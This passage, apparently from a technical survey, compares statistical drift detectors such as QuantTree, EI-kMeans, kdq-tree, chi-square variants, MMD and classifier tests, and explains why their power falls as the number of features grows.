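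| Satellite | 36 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Optdigits (handwriting) | 64 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

QuantTree was more reliable than EI-kMeans, with a worst result of 0.83. The changed mix of groups is close to the drift on which EI-kMeans had clearly beaten QuantTree before. This time EI-kMeans won on the three datasets with the most features, though by only 0.01 on Optdigits, lost on KDD-http and Shuttle, and tied on the other two. The outside evidence therefore supports an advantage for cluster bins when the mix of groups changes, but a smaller and less reliable one than the original experiments suggested.

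Asadi traces EI-kMeans's failures on KDD-http and Optdigits to its minimum-count rule, which reduced the partition to two bins. Two bins are enough to detect a change that moves probability from one to the other, as the changed mix in Optdigits evidently did. The anomalies in the same data apparently fell into the two bins in about the usual proportions, so the test did no better than chance. Some of this may be due to the implementation, which started from at most 25 bins and stopped adjusting the clusters at θ = 0.95, while the original algorithm continues to 1.5.

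When only 2% of the points were anomalous, the partitions' average AUCs fell to between 0.55 and 0.58. Ten unusual points in a window of 500 hardly change a histogram, wherever the boundaries are. Asadi's own statistic, the share of points that lie far from every known group, averaged 0.86. But it could not detect the changed mix, because none of the points in that case was unusual.

A comparison by Zhang and colleagues confirms that partitions are poor at detecting drift in small clusters. The clusters in their 14 datasets differed in size by up to 15 to 1, and only the smaller clusters drifted. Half of the 500 batches in each dataset had drift, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. EI-kMeans averaged 0.55, an online version of QuantTree 0.52 and QuantTree itself 0.51. With a 5% false positive rate, an accuracy of 0.55 means detecting only about 15% of the batches with drift. Much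 of EI-kMeans's lead came from two datasets, where its accuracy was 0.91 and 0.68. On most of the others, its accuracy was close to 0.50.

Much of this failure would occur with any chi-square test on the whole sample. Suppose a cluster containing a sixteenth of the data moves by half its standard deviation, and the test compares 2,000 reference points with 500 current points. Even if the bins captured the entire change, the noncentrality parameter λ would be only about 6, and a test with 30 bins would detect the change about a fifth of the time.

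The kdq-tree has had less outside testing. Stucchi and colleagues, Asadi, and Zhang and colleagues all left it out of their experiments. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) also leaves it out, on the grounds that a method that tracks principal components one at a time had already beaten it. The kdq-tree's good results in two dimensions therefore come mainly from one team's tests, and its erratic performance on MiniBooNE is a reason not to use it with many features.

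### Matching the partition to the expected drift

If the main worry is a faulty sensor or a bug that breaks the usual relationship between features, the partition should account for correlations. Weighted Kernel QuantTree had the highest average AUC for such shifts, but QuantTree after PCA did as well as the plain Mahalanobis version and is simpler to run. The evidence is consistent across seven datasets with 500 runs each, but it comes from one team and from artificial shifts that suit these methods.

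Cluster bins are worth trying for detecting a change in the mix of customers, species or other groups when there are many features. The evidence for them is moderate, with large gains on the spoken digits and the insects but mixed results from Asadi. Ordinary k-means is a reasonable alternative to EI-kMeans, since it missed only slightly more changes on the real data and raised fewer false alarms. With few features, there is no good reason to prefer either of them to QuantTree.

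QuantTree is a sensible default for detecting a broad change that moves many features at once, such as a new temperature or a different class of events. Several partitions detect such changes, but QuantTree's tree takes little compute and its threshold doesn't depend on the data. For drift in a small group or occasional unusual points, the evidence doesn't support using any of these partitions. Monitoring the group separately or counting the points that lie far from all known groups is better.

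These comparisons don't test EI-kMeans on whitened data, which are rotated and rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction. Whitening would give EI-kMeans the Mahalanobis distance and might help it detect small shifts. But it could also weaken the method's main strength, because the directions that separate clusters often have the largest variance, and whitening shrinks those the most. The studies also don't compare Kernel QuantTree with EI-kMeans on a changed mix of groups, where the weighted version of Kernel QuantTree might do well.

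A user can settle such questions for one stream by holding back part of the reference data, applying the changes that seem most likely (such as a biased sensor or twice as many customers from one region), and counting how often the test raises an alarm with each partition. The trial should be repeated with several splits, because results vary widely between reference samples.

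## Why these detectors lose power in high dimensions

Detectors using any of these partitions lose power as features are added, even when the number of bins doesn't grow exponentially as it does in a grid. Part of the loss comes from how the partition allocates its bins, and a better choice of bins could reduce it, but the rest would affect any test.

### Cuts that miss the changed feature

A QuantTree with 32 bins makes 31 cuts, and the algorithm of Boracchi and colleagues picks the feature for each cut at random. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, so the chance that the tree cuts a particular pixel at all is

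1 − (783/784)³¹ ≈ 3.9%

Suppose only one pixel changes, and it is independent of the others. If the tree does not split on that pixel, every bin keeps its old probability, and the test raises alarms only at its false positive rate. Even with unlimited data, the power at α = 0.05, averaged over the possible trees, can't exceed about 9%.

Even when the tree cuts on the feature that drifts, the test may miss the change. Suppose the first cut puts the top 1/32 of a normally distributed feature in its own bin, and the feature's mean then rises by one standard deviation. The bin's share of the points rises from 3% to 19%, and a test with 2,000 reference points and 200 current points will almost certainly detect the change. If the bin had held the bottom 1/32 instead, it would contain almost none of the six current points expected in it, but the test would detect the change only about a fifth of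 the time.

Neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, and real changes usually affect many pixels. If a 7 × 7 patch changes, the tree has about an 86% chance of cutting on at least one of its pixels. A change in the brightness of the whole image would affect almost any cut.

Even after the data is rotated, the tree has too few cuts. If the 784 features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each new axis mixes all of them, and 31 axes together capture about 4% of the squared length of a shift. The tree then registers a small part of every change, whereas without rotation it registers a few changes fully and misses the rest.

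Ordinary k-means has a similar limit. A point's position along the line joining two centres alone determines which centre is nearer. The lines joining thirty centres span at most 29 dimensions, so a shift at right angles to all of these lines leaves every point in its bin.

### Unrelated features dilute a change

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant features by adding independent, normally distributed features that did not change to two of their two-dimensional drifting datasets, for a total of 4, 6, 8, 10 or 20 features. In one dataset a single cluster moved, and in the other, one of four clusters did. They expected the extra features to make detection harder, so they raised the shifts from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.8 to 1.0 and doubled the reference sample to 4,000 points. The miss rates still rose with the number of features. EI-kMeans did best in most cases and kept its false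 positive rate below 5%.

These detectors lose power because the partition divides a fixed number of bins among all the features, which leaves fewer for each as features are added. The data still contain as much evidence of the drift. Someone who knew which feature had drifted could ignore the rest and do as well with 20 features as with two.

One can calculate how much this costs. For a small shift in the mean of a normally distributed feature, the share of the noncentrality parameter λ that a partition captures equals the share of the feature's variance that lies between the bins' averages. If two bins meet at the mean, their averages are 0.80 standard deviations on either side of it, and 0.80² gives the 64% from the earlier table of powers. A bin number can take only K values, so it carries at most log₂ K bits of information, and Shannon's rate–distortion theory limits how much variance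 so few bits can explain. For d independent normal features, the captured share, averaged over the features, is at most

1 − K^(−2/d)

This holds for every partition into K bins, whatever the bins' shape. The table applies this result to 32 bins and a shift of half a standard deviation in one feature, with 2,000 reference points, 200 current points and α = 0.05. The powers are approximate upper limits for partitions that favour no feature over another.

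| Features | Largest average share of λ | Highest power | Bins needed to capture half of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 99% | 2 |
| 8 | 58% | 83% | 16 |
| 20 | 29% | 44% | 1,024 |
| 32 | 19% | 28% | 65,536 |
| 64 | 10% | 15% | 4.3 billion |
| 784 | 0.9% | 6% | about 10¹¹⁸ |

A partition can do better than these figures for one feature if it uses most of its bins on that feature, but it then does worse for the others. This probably explains why, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the kdq-tree was the best method when the single cluster moved but had almost no power with four clusters. They attribute this to its lack of control over the number of points in each box. The order of its cuts would explain both results better, provided their program kept to the original order, which halves the first feature, then the second, and so on.

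A kdq-tree that is built on 4,000 points and stops splitting boxes with fewer than 100 points makes about six cuts to reach each final box. The drift was always in the first feature. For a single cluster, the first cut falls near the middle of that feature, which is the best place to detect a shift. With four clusters, it falls in the empty gap between them, and the next five cuts go to other features. If there are six or more features, the tree rarely cuts the first one again. If the single cluster had moved along the twentieth feature, the kdq-tree would probably have missed that drift too.

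### Distances become similar

Cluster bins depend on some points being much closer to a centre than others. With many independent features, this stops being true. The squared distance between two points is a sum of contributions, one from each of the d features, so its mean grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation only in proportion to √d. For standard normal features, the distance between two points averages about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large d is.

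With two features and 2,000 points, a typical point's farthest neighbour is around a hundred times as far away as its nearest. With 784 features, the ratio is about 1.2.

This hides small shifts from any detector that sorts points by distance, such as the Euclidean version of Kernel QuantTree. If one feature moves by a standard deviation, the average squared distance to a centre changes by only a few units. The squared distances of individual points have a standard deviation of about 3.5 for two features, 11 for 20 and 69 for 784.

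EI-kMeans has two further problems. It places its first centre by looking for the most isolated point, but when all distances are similar, nearly every point is about equally isolated. The factors it uses to even out cluster sizes also become too coarse. Suppose there are 784 independent features and each centre is the average of 67 points. A new point is then about 28 units from every centre, and its distances to any two of them typically differ by well under 1%. Raising one cluster's factor by 1% would therefore send most of its new points to other clusters.

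These figures are for independent features with equal variance, which is the worst case for distances. When features are strongly correlated or form well-separated groups, distances behave as if there were far fewer features. EI-kMeans detected every class change in the MiniBooNE data, which has 50 features.

### Detectability loss

In *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) found a similar decline in power, which they call detectability loss, in a detector that uses no bins and knows the reference density exactly. This suggests that the crudeness of histograms is not the only cause.

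The detector computes the log-likelihood of each point, L(x) = log p₀(x), which is low for points that would be unusual under the reference distribution. It then compares the values of L in an old window and a new one. Alippi and colleagues measure the size of a change by the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, sKL, which is the divergence of p₀ from p₁ plus that of p₁ from p₀. For one normal feature, an sKL of 1 corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation. They measure detectability by a signal-to-noise ratio:

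SNR = (average of L before − average of L after)² / (variance of L before + variance of L after)

The argument has two steps. They assume that the change rotates and shifts the data without altering their shape. The difference between the two averages of L can then be no larger than sKL, because the gap between them is itself a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. The second step concerns the noise. If p₀ is Gaussian, L is a constant minus half a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom, so its variance is d/2. Together these give

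SNR ≤ 2 · sKL² / d

For a change of fixed size, the bound falls in proportion to 1/d. Suppose one of d independent standard normal features shifts by one standard deviation. The average of L falls by 1/2 for any d, and its variance is d/2 before the shift and d/2 + 1 after it, so the SNR is 1/(4(d + 1)). With 500 points in each window, a one-sided t-test on L at α = 0.05 would detect the shift 98% of the time with 8 features, 62% with 32 and 25% with 128.

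Alippi and colleagues' simulations show the same decline, using 10,000 runs for each number of features from 1 to 128. Both the t-test and the Lepage test, which also responds to changes in the spread of L, lost power. Estimating the density from data made the loss worse, especially when the training set did not grow with d. They also took random subsets of features from measurements of white wines (11 features) and from MiniBooNE, and added changes with an sKL of about 1. The power had almost halved by about ten features.

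The result depends on holding sKL fixed. Alippi and colleagues acknowledge that if every feature shifts by the same amount, sKL grows in proportion to d and the change becomes easier to detect. Their proof covers Gaussian data, and a similar argument covers data with independent features. For mixtures of Gaussians, they rely on simulations, in which the variance of L also grew linearly with d.

The loss of power comes mainly from using the log-likelihood, L, though it is sometimes described as intrinsic to detecting change. For Gaussian data, L depends only on how far a point lies from the centre, not in which direction. Hotelling's test compares the average vectors of the two windows, so it also uses the direction. With 64 features and 500 points per window, it would detect the shift of one standard deviation almost every time, while the t-test on L would detect it about 40% of the time.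 Hotelling's test also loses power as d grows, but much more slowly, and it can't detect changes that leave the averages unchanged.

Boracchi and colleagues also kept sKL at 1 when they tested QuantTree on Gaussian data with 2, 8, 32 and 64 features, using 250 pairs of distributions for each. Power clearly fell as the number of features increased. The false positive rate stayed under control, so a badly set threshold did not cause the decline. They describe the decline as consistent with detectability loss.

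The theorem does not cover QuantTree, however, because QuantTree doesn't compute a likelihood. A more direct explanation is that a bin number carries limited information. For small shifts, 32 bins can capture on average at most 97%, 58%, 19% and 10% of λ at those four numbers of features. The team also used 128 bins, which raises the last figure only to 14% and quadruples the degrees of freedom.

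### A limit on every test

A test that assumes nothing about the shape of the change has a limit on its power, whichever statistic it uses. Ingster derived this limit for one feature, and *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama, 2016) extended it to any number of features.

They consider densities on a cube with sides of length 1 and limit how abruptly a density may vary, using a smoothness parameter s. With s = 1, its slope can't exceed a fixed value, and larger values of s also restrict its higher derivatives. The size of a change is the square root of ∫(p₀ − p₁)². If n is the size of the smaller sample, the smallest change that a test can reliably detect in the worst case shrinks in proportion to

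n^(−2s/(4s + d))

Below a constant times this size, every test's highest false positive rate and highest miss rate add up to at least one half.

The proof constructs changes that are hard to detect. It starts with a uniform density and divides the cube into small cells. In each cell, it raises the density in one part and lowers it by the same amount in another, choosing at random which part gains. Because the choice is random, a single point gives no evidence of the change. The evidence comes only from points that share a cell, which land in the same part slightly more often than they would under the uniform density. The number of cells grows exponentially with d, so points rarely share a cell when d is large.

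Halving the smallest detectable change requires 2^((4s + d)/(2s)) times as much data:

| Features | s = 1 | s = 5 | One fixed direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times | 4.3 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 8 times | 4.6 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times | 16 times | 4 times |

A chi-square test on a regular grid achieves this rate, so in the worst case binning is as good as any other method, up to a constant factor. This requires the right number of intervals per feature, which is about n^(2/(4s + d)). With s = 1 and 20 features, this formula gives fewer than two intervals until n reaches 4,096, and two intervals per feature already make about a million bins. Once d exceeds 4s, the best grid has more bins than there are points, and Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend setting the test's threshold by permutation.

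In a simpler example from the same paper, a uniform distribution over 20 features has about a millionth of its mass in the inner cube from 1/4 to 3/4 on every axis. A sample of 2,000 points will almost certainly miss that cube entirely, and no test can then detect a change confined to it. Such a change would affect only about one input in a million. The randomly signed changes in the proof are more worrying because they can be spread over the whole space.

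Many real drifts are easier to detect than this worst case. The last column of the table covers changes of the form p₁ = p₀ + εh, where the pattern h stays fixed and only its size ε shrinks. Halving the detectable ε then takes four times as much data, regardless of the number of features. Arias-Castro and colleagues find it hard to justify a fixed h when neither distribution is known, and they object that this measure of performance hides the effect of dimension. That is a fair criticism of a general claim that a test works in high dimensions. But a team worried about one particular sensor knows which pattern to look for, so the fourfold figure is relevant to them as long as their bins respond to that pattern.

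Another exception occurs when both distributions lie on the same surface of dimension d₀ inside the d-dimensional cube, as happens when a few underlying quantities determine all the features. The rate then depends on d₀ instead of d. If 20 features lie on a two-dimensional surface and s = 1, halving the smallest detectable change takes 8 times as much data instead of 4,096 times as much. The grid test can be used without knowing where the surface is, because bins away from it stay empty, but the best bin width depends on d₀. If d₀ or s is unknown, one can run the test with several bin widths and a stricter threshold for each, which increases the smallest detectable change by a factor of at most about √(log n).

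The theorem for surfaces does not cover drift that moves the data off the surface. Such drift can be easy to detect if many points enter bins that held no reference points, or hard if the points move much less than the width of a bin.

### Why nearly empty bins hurt Pearson's statistic

When the data has many features, the best grid leaves most bins empty, which makes the chi-square threshold unreliable. Simulation or shuffling can provide a correct threshold, but Pearson's statistic may still have little power.

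These detectors lose power because the chi-square statistic divides by each bin's expected count, which makes bins with small expected counts noisy. If a bin's expected count is 0.05, a single point there adds (1 − 0.05)²/0.05, or about 18, to the statistic. The variance of a bin's contribution is roughly 2 + 1/E, where E is its expected count, so this bin adds about eleven times as much variance as a well-filled one.

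Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, simulated 400 points in 1,000 bins whose probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The expected count is 53 in the largest bin and 0.05 in the smallest. Without any change, Pearson's statistic has a standard deviation of about 94, compared with 45 under the chi-square distribution. Suppose the largest bin gains ten percentage points of probability at the expense of all the others. Its expected count rises from 53 to 93, an increase of almost six standard deviations, which would be noticeable from that bin alone. Yet Pearson's statistic falls by about 80 on average. The changed proportions add about 34 to it, but the other 999 bins each lose about 12% of their probability, so fewer points land in the rare bins, where each point adds a lot to the statistic. This lowers it by about 115.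 The test is therefore less likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed.

A correction appears in a companion paper by Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials*. Their truncated chi-square statistic is

T = Σ [ (C_k − n·p_k)² − C_k ] / max(p_k, 1/K)

where C_k is the current count and p_k the known reference probability. The maximum in the denominator stops very small probabilities from inflating the noise. Subtracting C_k nearly cancels the contribution of a lone point in a rare bin, so such bins matter mainly when two or more points share them. In the same example, T/n has a standard deviation of about 22. The change now raises it by about 34, or one and a half standard deviations.

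The threshold comes from simulating samples with the reference probabilities. With this threshold, the truncated test achieves the best possible worst-case rate. The smallest total variation distance it can reliably detect is proportional to K^(1/4)/√n, so sixteen times as many bins require only four times as many points to detect the same distance. The test can therefore work even when most bins are empty. But a grid with two intervals per feature has K = 2^d bins, so the required sample still doubles with every two features added.

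The truncated test does not always have the most power. In simulations with 200 points and 2,000 bins, Balakrishnan and Wasserman found that it performed about as well as Pearson's test and the likelihood-ratio test when all the bins were equally probable. When the probabilities were unequal, those two tests could fail badly if only the two most probable bins changed, but they outperformed the truncated test if all the bins changed a little.

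For QuantTree, the correction makes no difference. If every p_k is 1/K, the truncated statistic equals n times Pearson's statistic minus a constant, so with simulated thresholds the two tests always agree. Equal probabilities already prevent the rare bins that cause the problem. The correction is useful for grids and kdq-trees, where bin probabilities can be very unequal.

Drift detectors also have to estimate the reference probabilities from a sample. In theory, this reduces power only slightly once there are at least as many reference points as bins, but the choice of statistic still matters. Balakrishnan and Wasserman compared samples of 2,000 and 200 points, the sizes used in many of the examples above, over 400 bins with permutation thresholds. A version of the chi-square statistic that is optimal for equal samples could lose power when one sample became larger. Total variation had nearly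 as much power as a test given the exact reference distribution. Pearson's statistic had usually done better with well-filled bins, so the choice depends on how full the bins are.

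## Reducing the dimension before binning, and tests without bins

A histogram with 32 bins can capture the joint distribution of two or three features but not of 784, so many monitors reduce each point to a shorter list of numbers before comparing the samples. This reduction can't create drift, because if p₀ and p₁ are equal, any fixed function of the features has the same distribution under both. But it can hide drift, because two different distributions may become identical once some information is lost.

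The function should not depend on the reference points that the test uses. Fitting it to them can cause extra false alarms, as the fitted distances did in Kernel QuantTree. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by fitting every reduction on the training set and comparing two other sets of points.

### What each reduction discards

Principal component analysis keeps the few axes along which the training points vary most and drops the rest, so a drift along a dropped axis can't be detected. (The rotation used with QuantTree keeps all the axes.) In the earlier example of 50 correlated features, ten directions hold 99% of the variance. The shift in that example adds 16.01 to the average squared Mahalanobis distance, and the forty low-variance directions account for 16.00 of it, so dropping them would discard 99.9% of the evidence of drift. People often choose the number of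 components by the share of variance explained, which is a poor guide for detecting drift.

A random projection replaces the features with a few randomly weighted sums of them. It needs no fitting and favours no direction, but it would not help much here either. Each sum would have a variance of about 1, nearly all of it from the wide directions, and the shift would move a typical sum by only about 0.07. Testing the sums separately would require thousands of current points to detect that.

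A neural network's internal representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes before the network produces its output. The information an embedding keeps depends on how the network was trained. A network trained to find pneumonia keeps information that helps with that task and may lose traces of the scanner that made the image. An autoencoder, which learns to compress an input and rebuild it, mostly keeps what matters for rebuilding and can lose faint details. Developers can also train a network on unlabelled images, for instance to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image, and such a network tends to retain more of the image's general character.

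The most drastic reduction keeps only the model's own answer.

### Predicted classes as bins

A classifier that assigns every input to one of K classes divides the feature space into K regions, so its predicted classes can serve as the bins. The chi-square test then compares how often the classifier predicts each class for the reference points and for the current points. The reference points should be held-out data, because the classifier may have memorised the labels of its training points and predict classes in different proportions on new ones.

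Suppose a company's model sorts customers' messages into four classes. (The counts are invented.)

| | Billing | Delivery | Returns | Other | X² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (2,000 messages) | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 | |
| Week A (200 messages) | 80 | 48 | 52 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Week B (200 messages) | 101 | 49 | 31 | 19 | 0.1 |

The 5% threshold for three degrees of freedom is 7.81. In week A, a faulty product has increased the share of messages about returns from 15% to 26%, and the test raises an alarm. In week B, half the customers have started writing in a language that the model handles badly. The model makes many more mistakes, but it labels about as many billing messages "delivery" as delivery messages "billing". Every class gains about as many messages as it loses through such mistakes, so the statistic is close to zero although the model is failing.

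The test is best suited to changes in the proportions of the true classes. Suppose that the inputs within each class stay the same, and let C be the matrix whose entry C_ij is the probability that the model predicts class i for a point of true class j. Then

predicted class frequencies = C · true class frequencies

If C is invertible, any change in the true frequencies also changes the predicted ones, by an amount that depends on the model's accuracy. With two classes, the predicted share of positives changes by (a + b − 1) times the change in the true share, where a and b are the model's accuracies on positives and negatives.

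If the true share of one class rises from 10% to 20%, a test on the true labels of 2,000 reference and 200 current points would detect the change 99% of the time. A test on a model's predictions would detect it about 93% of the time if the model has 95% accuracy in each class, but only about 21% of the time if the accuracy is 70%. Similarly, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, found across 21 datasets that a test on a model's outputs detected fewer changes as they replaced more of its predictions with random ones.

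A predicted class also does not show the model's confidence, since it stays the same if the probability of the winning class falls from 0.99 to 0.60. One can instead compare the probabilities the model gives each class, usually with one Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test per class and a Bonferroni correction. With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so the second test repeats the first and the correction needlessly halves the false positive rate. A chi-square test could use the same information by dividing each class into a confident bin and an uncertain one.

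*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor for systems in which a language model chooses among options. The monitor uses a chi-square test to compare the frequencies of predicted labels in a window of 50 items with their reference frequencies. With more than ten labels, at least one label has an expected count below 5, so the usual threshold may be unreliable. The developers instead used simulation to set the threshold so that the monitor raises an alarm on at most 5% of streams without drift.

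### Kernel and classifier tests

Two common tests compare the samples without any bins. The first, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points much farther apart than σ, which people often set to the median distance between points. The squared MMD is

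MMD² = (average κ within the reference sample) + (average κ within the current sample) − 2 · (average κ between the samples)

For example, if the three averages are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.40, MMD² is 0.06. Without drift it is close to zero, because a point is on average as similar to the other sample as to its own. With this kernel, the true MMD is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so gains and losses can't cancel completely, as they can in an offset bin. With finite samples, though, σ acts somewhat like a bin width, and a change on a much finer scale barely affects the similarities.

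The threshold usually comes from a permutation test. Computing all the pairwise distances is easy for 2,200 points, which make about 2.4 million pairs, but hard for a million points, which make 500 billion. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* proposes dividing the samples into small batches, computing distances only between paired batches, and applying a t-test to the results. With 5,000 points in 50 batches of 100, this takes about a fiftieth of the comparisons and needs no shuffling.

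Random Fourier features are another way to reduce the computation. The program draws D random directions w and offsets b once, then replaces each point x with the D numbers cos(w · x + b). Averaging these numbers over each sample gives two vectors of length D, and the squared distance between them, suitably scaled, approximates MMD². The computation grows in proportion to the number of points, and the monitor stores only D averages for the reference sample, much as a histogram stores K counts.

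The second test trains a new classifier to tell reference points from current ones. It uses half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. Without drift, the classifier can only guess, so with equal numbers of test points its accuracy should be about 50%. With 100 test points from each sample, the test raises an alarm at α = 0.05 if the classifier labels at least 113 of the 200 correctly. The samples must be of similar size, or the accuracy needs a different baseline. If ten elevenths of the points were reference points, a classifier that labeled every point "reference" would be right 91% of the time.

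| Test | Work for each new batch | Source of the threshold | Help in locating a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square on fixed bins | Assign n points to bins | Chi-square distribution or simulation | Residual of each bin |
| Exact MMD | Compare all pairs, then shuffle | Permutations | Points more similar to one sample than to the other |
| MMD with random features | Compute n·D cosines | Permutations or past data without drift | Little, because the averages mix all features |
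| Classifier | Train and test a model | Binomial distribution on held-out points | Points that it most confidently assigns to the current sample |

Training a model for every batch takes a lot of computation, but the classifier's examples can be very informative. In *Failing Loudly*, several tests detected a difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that people had assumed was split at random. Many of the images the classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

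Tests without bins also have trouble detecting rare anomalies. In Asadi's experiments, when 2% of a window's points were anomalous, no general two-sample detector had an average AUC above 0.73. An AUC of 0.73 is still better than the partitions' 0.55 to 0.58.

### *Failing Loudly* and later studies

*Failing Loudly* (2019) was the first broad comparison of these combinations on images. Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST, which has 784 features, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation, images altered to fool the model and the removal of one class. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant points. They tested between 10 and 10,000 current points, with five random splits of the data for each setting, but ran MMD on at most 1,000 points because of the computation it requires. The table gives the share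 of shifts detected at α = 0.05.

| Method | 100 points | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Chi-square test on predicted classes | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| KS tests on 32 principal components | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.28 | 0.55 | |
| MMD after an untrained autoencoder | 0.43 | 0.61 | |
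| Classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Tests on the class probabilities did best overall, while the chi-square test on predicted classes was among the weakest methods, so discarding the model's confidence clearly hurt detection. The team was surprised that separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD.

The averages include some changes that hardly any test could detect, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute figures. For example, removing 10% of one class out of ten equally common ones lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%. With 1,000 current points and perfectly known reference frequencies, λ would be about 0.9, and even a chi-square test on the true labels would have only about 8% power.

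Not all later studies reproduced the ranking. Pullu and colleagues repeated the experiments with KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the originals by only 0.03 to 0.05 on average. But they did not repeat the tests on model outputs, so their replication provides no evidence about the best-known result.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt did test model outputs, on 21 tables of data with random forests as the models. With 1,000 points, the KS tests on individual features had an average accuracy of 0.69, the classifier 0.66, the KS tests on class probabilities 0.54, and the chi-square test on predicted classes 0.27. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 0.09. The detection rates for three of the changes show why the order differed from that in *Failing Loudly*:

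| Change | Chi-square, predicted classes | KS, class probabilities | KS, features | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Slight noise added | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Moderate noise added | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Tests on model outputs were better at detecting changes in the class proportions, and tests on the features were better at detecting changes in the inputs. These detection rates are not ordinary powers, because the researchers averaged the p-values of five runs and counted a detection only if the average was below the threshold. A single run with a p-value of 0.3 was enough to prevent a detection.

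The same division is even clearer in medical images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared KS tests on class probabilities with MMD on embeddings reduced to 32 principal components. The tests on class probabilities were much better at detecting a change in how common a disease was, but they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. When the mix of mammography machines changed, a test on the class probabilities from 250 exams detected 25% of the changes, while MMD detected at least 80% with every trained network the team tried. Each exam had four images, so the team shuffled whole exams to keep related images together and avoid extra false alarms.

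Other medical studies are more favourable to outputs. Roschewitz and colleagues report that *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) found MMD less accurate on retinal images than either class probabilities or a classifier. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes an experiment with synthetic drift in which outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as outputs combined with autoencoder features. The studies probably disagree because they tested different kinds of drift and took features from different networks. Drift that affects what the model is trained to detect will show in its outputs, but a change of scanner may not.

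It therefore makes sense to test the outputs and the features separately and correct for running both tests. Roschewitz and colleagues did this with a Bonferroni correction. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt got their best results from such a pair after estimating its threshold from 100 random splits of data without drift. With 2,000 points, the pair's accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.75 for feature tests alone at the ordinary threshold. Part of the gain came from replacing the Bonferroni correction, which is too strict for overlapping tests. For the class probabilities of two-class models, the estimated threshold for each p-value averaged 0.089, compared with 0.025 under Bonferroni.

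### A test on 137.5 million rows

In October 2026, Pullu and colleagues reported a comparison of five multi-column tests on a table that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. The table has about 137.5 million rows, and they used 11 features, including a yes-or-no label they constructed. They split the data into 50 consecutive blocks of about 2.75 million rows and compared each block with a fixed reference sample. They created drift by changing only some of the labels. At full strength, the drift changed about 26% of the labels in a block in the strong setting and 1.4% in the weak one.

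MMD with 200 random Fourier features did best. In the strong setting, it raised an alarm on 80.4% of blocks with drift and 3.2% of blocks without, averaged over sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. It took about 2.7 seconds per block. The sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the samples along random directions, detected slightly more drift (82.7%) but raised false alarms on about 10% of blocks without drift. In the weak setting, the fast MMD test detected nothing, and the Wasserstein test's detection rate was little higher than its false positive rate.

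Exact MMD was slower, at 36 seconds per block, although it used only 3,000 rows from each side. It also raised an alarm on 98% of the blocks without drift. Pullu and colleagues suspect that small differences in σ between blocks caused this. A simpler explanation is that the identifier columns, which had already spoiled the KS tests, really differed between the reference rows and the current rows, in which case a permutation test should raise an alarm. The fast version avoided the problem because its threshold came from 29 blocks of the stream before the drift began, so it allowed for the usual difference between blocks and reference.

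That threshold also helps explain the failure to detect weak drift. It was about 15 times the average statistic for blocks without drift, largely because of one unusual block in which 19.1% of the labels were positive instead of the usual 21.9%. The weak drift raised the share of positives by only about 0.6 percentage points. With so many rows, a two-bin chi-square test on the label would detect even a change that small about 99% of the time if blocks otherwise differed only by sampling noise. But the natural differences between blocks were sometimes larger than the drift, and a threshold high enough to allow for them will miss it.

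The 3.2% false positive rate is less certain than it looks because it corresponds to one false alarm in each of the four strong scenarios, almost certainly on the same unusual block. The rate also includes the blocks used to set the threshold. The study didn't test adaptive histograms such as QuantTree or the kdq-tree, so it gives no evidence on whether the fast kernel test outperforms them.

### Monitoring text and image embeddings

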